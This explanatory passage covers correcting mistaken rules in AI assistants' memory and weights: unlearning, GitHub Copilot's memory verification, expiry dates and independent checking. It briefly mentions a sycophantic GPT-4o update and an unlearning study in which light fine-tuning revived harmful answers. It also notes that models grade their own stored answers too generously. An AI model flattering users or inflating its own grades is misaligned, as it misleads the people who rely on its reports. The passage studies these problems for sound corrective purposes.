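Complete records are hard to keep because agents write memories from other memories. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that summaries often lose the links a system would need to find everything derived from a source.

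*Forget the Lineage* also found that the memory tool Mem0 copies the text of deleted memories into a history table, which is a problem if the text is private. Archiving a mistaken rule does no harm if the assistant never reads the archive, and the copy may help someone trace where the rule came from.

### Removing a habit from weights

A company that has trained the ban into its assistant can return to an earlier version, retrain without the faulty corrections, or train the current version further to remove the habit.

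Returning to an earlier version can be quick. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a rollback discards everything useful the model has learned since then, so the leaflet assistant might go back to trimming safety warnings. If the ban has influenced the training data from the start, there may be no earlier version free of its effects.

Retraining without the faulty corrections has a similar drawback. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) notes that retraining is expensive, and that examples with a bad influence on one prompt may have a good influence on others. For example, an editor who moved a preposition may have restored a safety warning in the same edit. The paper proposes unlearning instead, which here means further training to reduce the influence of selected examples.

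Researchers have tested unlearning mostly on dangerous knowledge, and it often damages other abilities. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares methods that removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge from Qwen3-8B. The simplest method, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) from 8.42 to 14.85. A method that changed only selected weights raised it to 8.91.

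Closely related skills are at particular risk. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods have difficulty suppressing hazardous answers without damaging related but harmless expertise. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict such damage before anyone changes the model. Removing "in which" from the leaflet assistant might also make its contracts too informal.

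The unwanted behaviour can also come back. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), researchers made a model forget nearly everything outside a chosen field, including how to answer harmful requests. After the model was fine-tuned on only 400 ordinary examples, about 40% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. The researchers concluded that unlearning had suppressed the harmful abilities without erasing them.

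Developers can try to make unlearning last, but *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that this can leave a model much worse at learning new tasks. That would be a serious problem for a company that trains its assistant on new edits every month.

A stylistic habit may be easier to change than dangerous knowledge, because the company can collect new choices that favour the other wording. If the data contain 70 choices for "in which" and 30 against, 40 more against would bring the reward gap to zero. But the company would have to show editors both wordings, because an assistant that always writes "in which" produces no drafts with the alternative. None of these unlearning studies tested this approach on a stylistic habit.

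### Which safeguards researchers have tested

If the company keeps the cases behind each rule, it can find what else depends on a bad one. Systems built on ripple-down rules have stored such cases for decades. Experiments by Saleh's and Zhao's teams show that complete records of sources make thorough removal possible, but the teams didn't test whether people with access to the cases notice more bad rules. The company should also record which rules were in the prompt when the assistant wrote each draft. Otherwise, 100 unedited drafts with "in which" will look like independent support for the ban.

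GitHub's *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (January 2026) describes how its coding assistant **checks a memory against its source**. When an agent learns something useful about a project, such as that three files must contain the same version number, it stores the fact with references to the relevant lines of code. Another agent is supposed to read those lines before using the memory. If they contradict the memory, the system encourages the agent to save a corrected version.

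GitHub tested whether agents would catch false memories by planting some that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case. In a trial with real users, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. That trial tested the memory system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

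This kind of check works when the source can show that a memory is wrong. If a project's code contains the same mistake throughout, a memory that repeats the mistake will match the code and pass. The ban would also pass if it cited the 70 editors' edits, because the editors did make them. The check could catch the error only if the ban cited a usage guide instead.

**Expiry dates** would make the company reconsider a rule after a set time. In a related feature, Copilot gives agents the most recent memories, and an agent can renew a memory's date if the memory passes the check and proves useful. GitHub reports no separate test of this feature. A shared error could be renewed indefinitely, while a correct rule that is rarely needed, such as the warning about limescale remover on marble, might expire.

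Wang's team ran the closest test, using an Anti-Persistence agent that gave less weight to older results when choosing what kind of guidance to write. On ALFWorld, Qwen succeeded 88.7% of the time with no discount for age, 96.0% with a very small discount, and 87.3% and 90.0% with two larger ones. These results show no clear trend, and the experiment didn't test expiry dates for rules. When a rule expires, the company could leave it out of some prompts for a while so that editors see both wordings again.

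There is better evidence for **independent verification**. Asadolahi's team had various checkers regrade Claude Haiku 4.5's stored answers, then lowered the grades that seemed too high. At first, the correlation between the stored grades and the truth was 0.22. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. GPT-5.4 raised it only to 0.32, and a panel of three GPT-5.4 models raised it only to 0.27. The smallest model in the panel, when used alone, lowered it to 0.06. The panel's models tended to make the same mistakes, so combining them helped little.

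Asadolahi and colleagues derive why shared mistakes matter so much. Let $b$ be the error in a stored grade, and let the checker's error be $\beta b + \eta$, where $\beta$ is how much of the original error the checker repeats and $\eta$ is unrelated noise. Moving every stored grade part of the way toward the checker's grade can reduce the variance of the errors by at most

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)^2}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

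for $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $b$ and $\eta$ have the same variance, a fully independent checker ($\beta = 0$) can remove half of the error variance. A checker with $\beta = 0.5$ can remove a fifth, and one with $\beta = 1$ can remove none. For the leaflet company, a second editor who learned the same rule at school is close to the last case, however careful that editor is.

The team also tested verification on the agent that writes database queries, using 1,534 questions. The agent answered 52.4% correctly without memory and 54.0% with memories it had graded itself. Simple software then lowered the grades of stored queries that failed to run, returned nothing, or contained a name that wasn't in the question. This raised accuracy to 56.9%, although the software had no access to the correct answers.

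When Wang's team had GPT-5.5 approve each new rule before a shopping agent stored it, the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so even rules approved by a strong model can reduce performance.

The company could **record dissent** by noting next to the ban that 70 editors supported it and 30 didn't. It should collect the editors' opinions before they see the assistant's version. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this by showing people a model's labels only after they had chosen their own. The results from Schroeder's team suggest that this order matters, but none of these studies tested whether a record of dissent leads anyone to correct a rule.

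Anti-Persistence **rebuilds guidance from raw cases**. Of the four designs, it had the highest average success rate and used the fewest model calls on average. But the raw records can still contain actions that earlier guidance caused, so errors can return through them. The method also gives up the benefit of keeping a reliable rule and leaves no lasting rule file for an auditor to read.

Rebuilding the guidance wouldn't remove the leaflet company's shared error, because a model writing it from the stored edits would probably propose the ban each time. Someone would have to mark the edits as mistaken or store the dictionary's advice alongside them.
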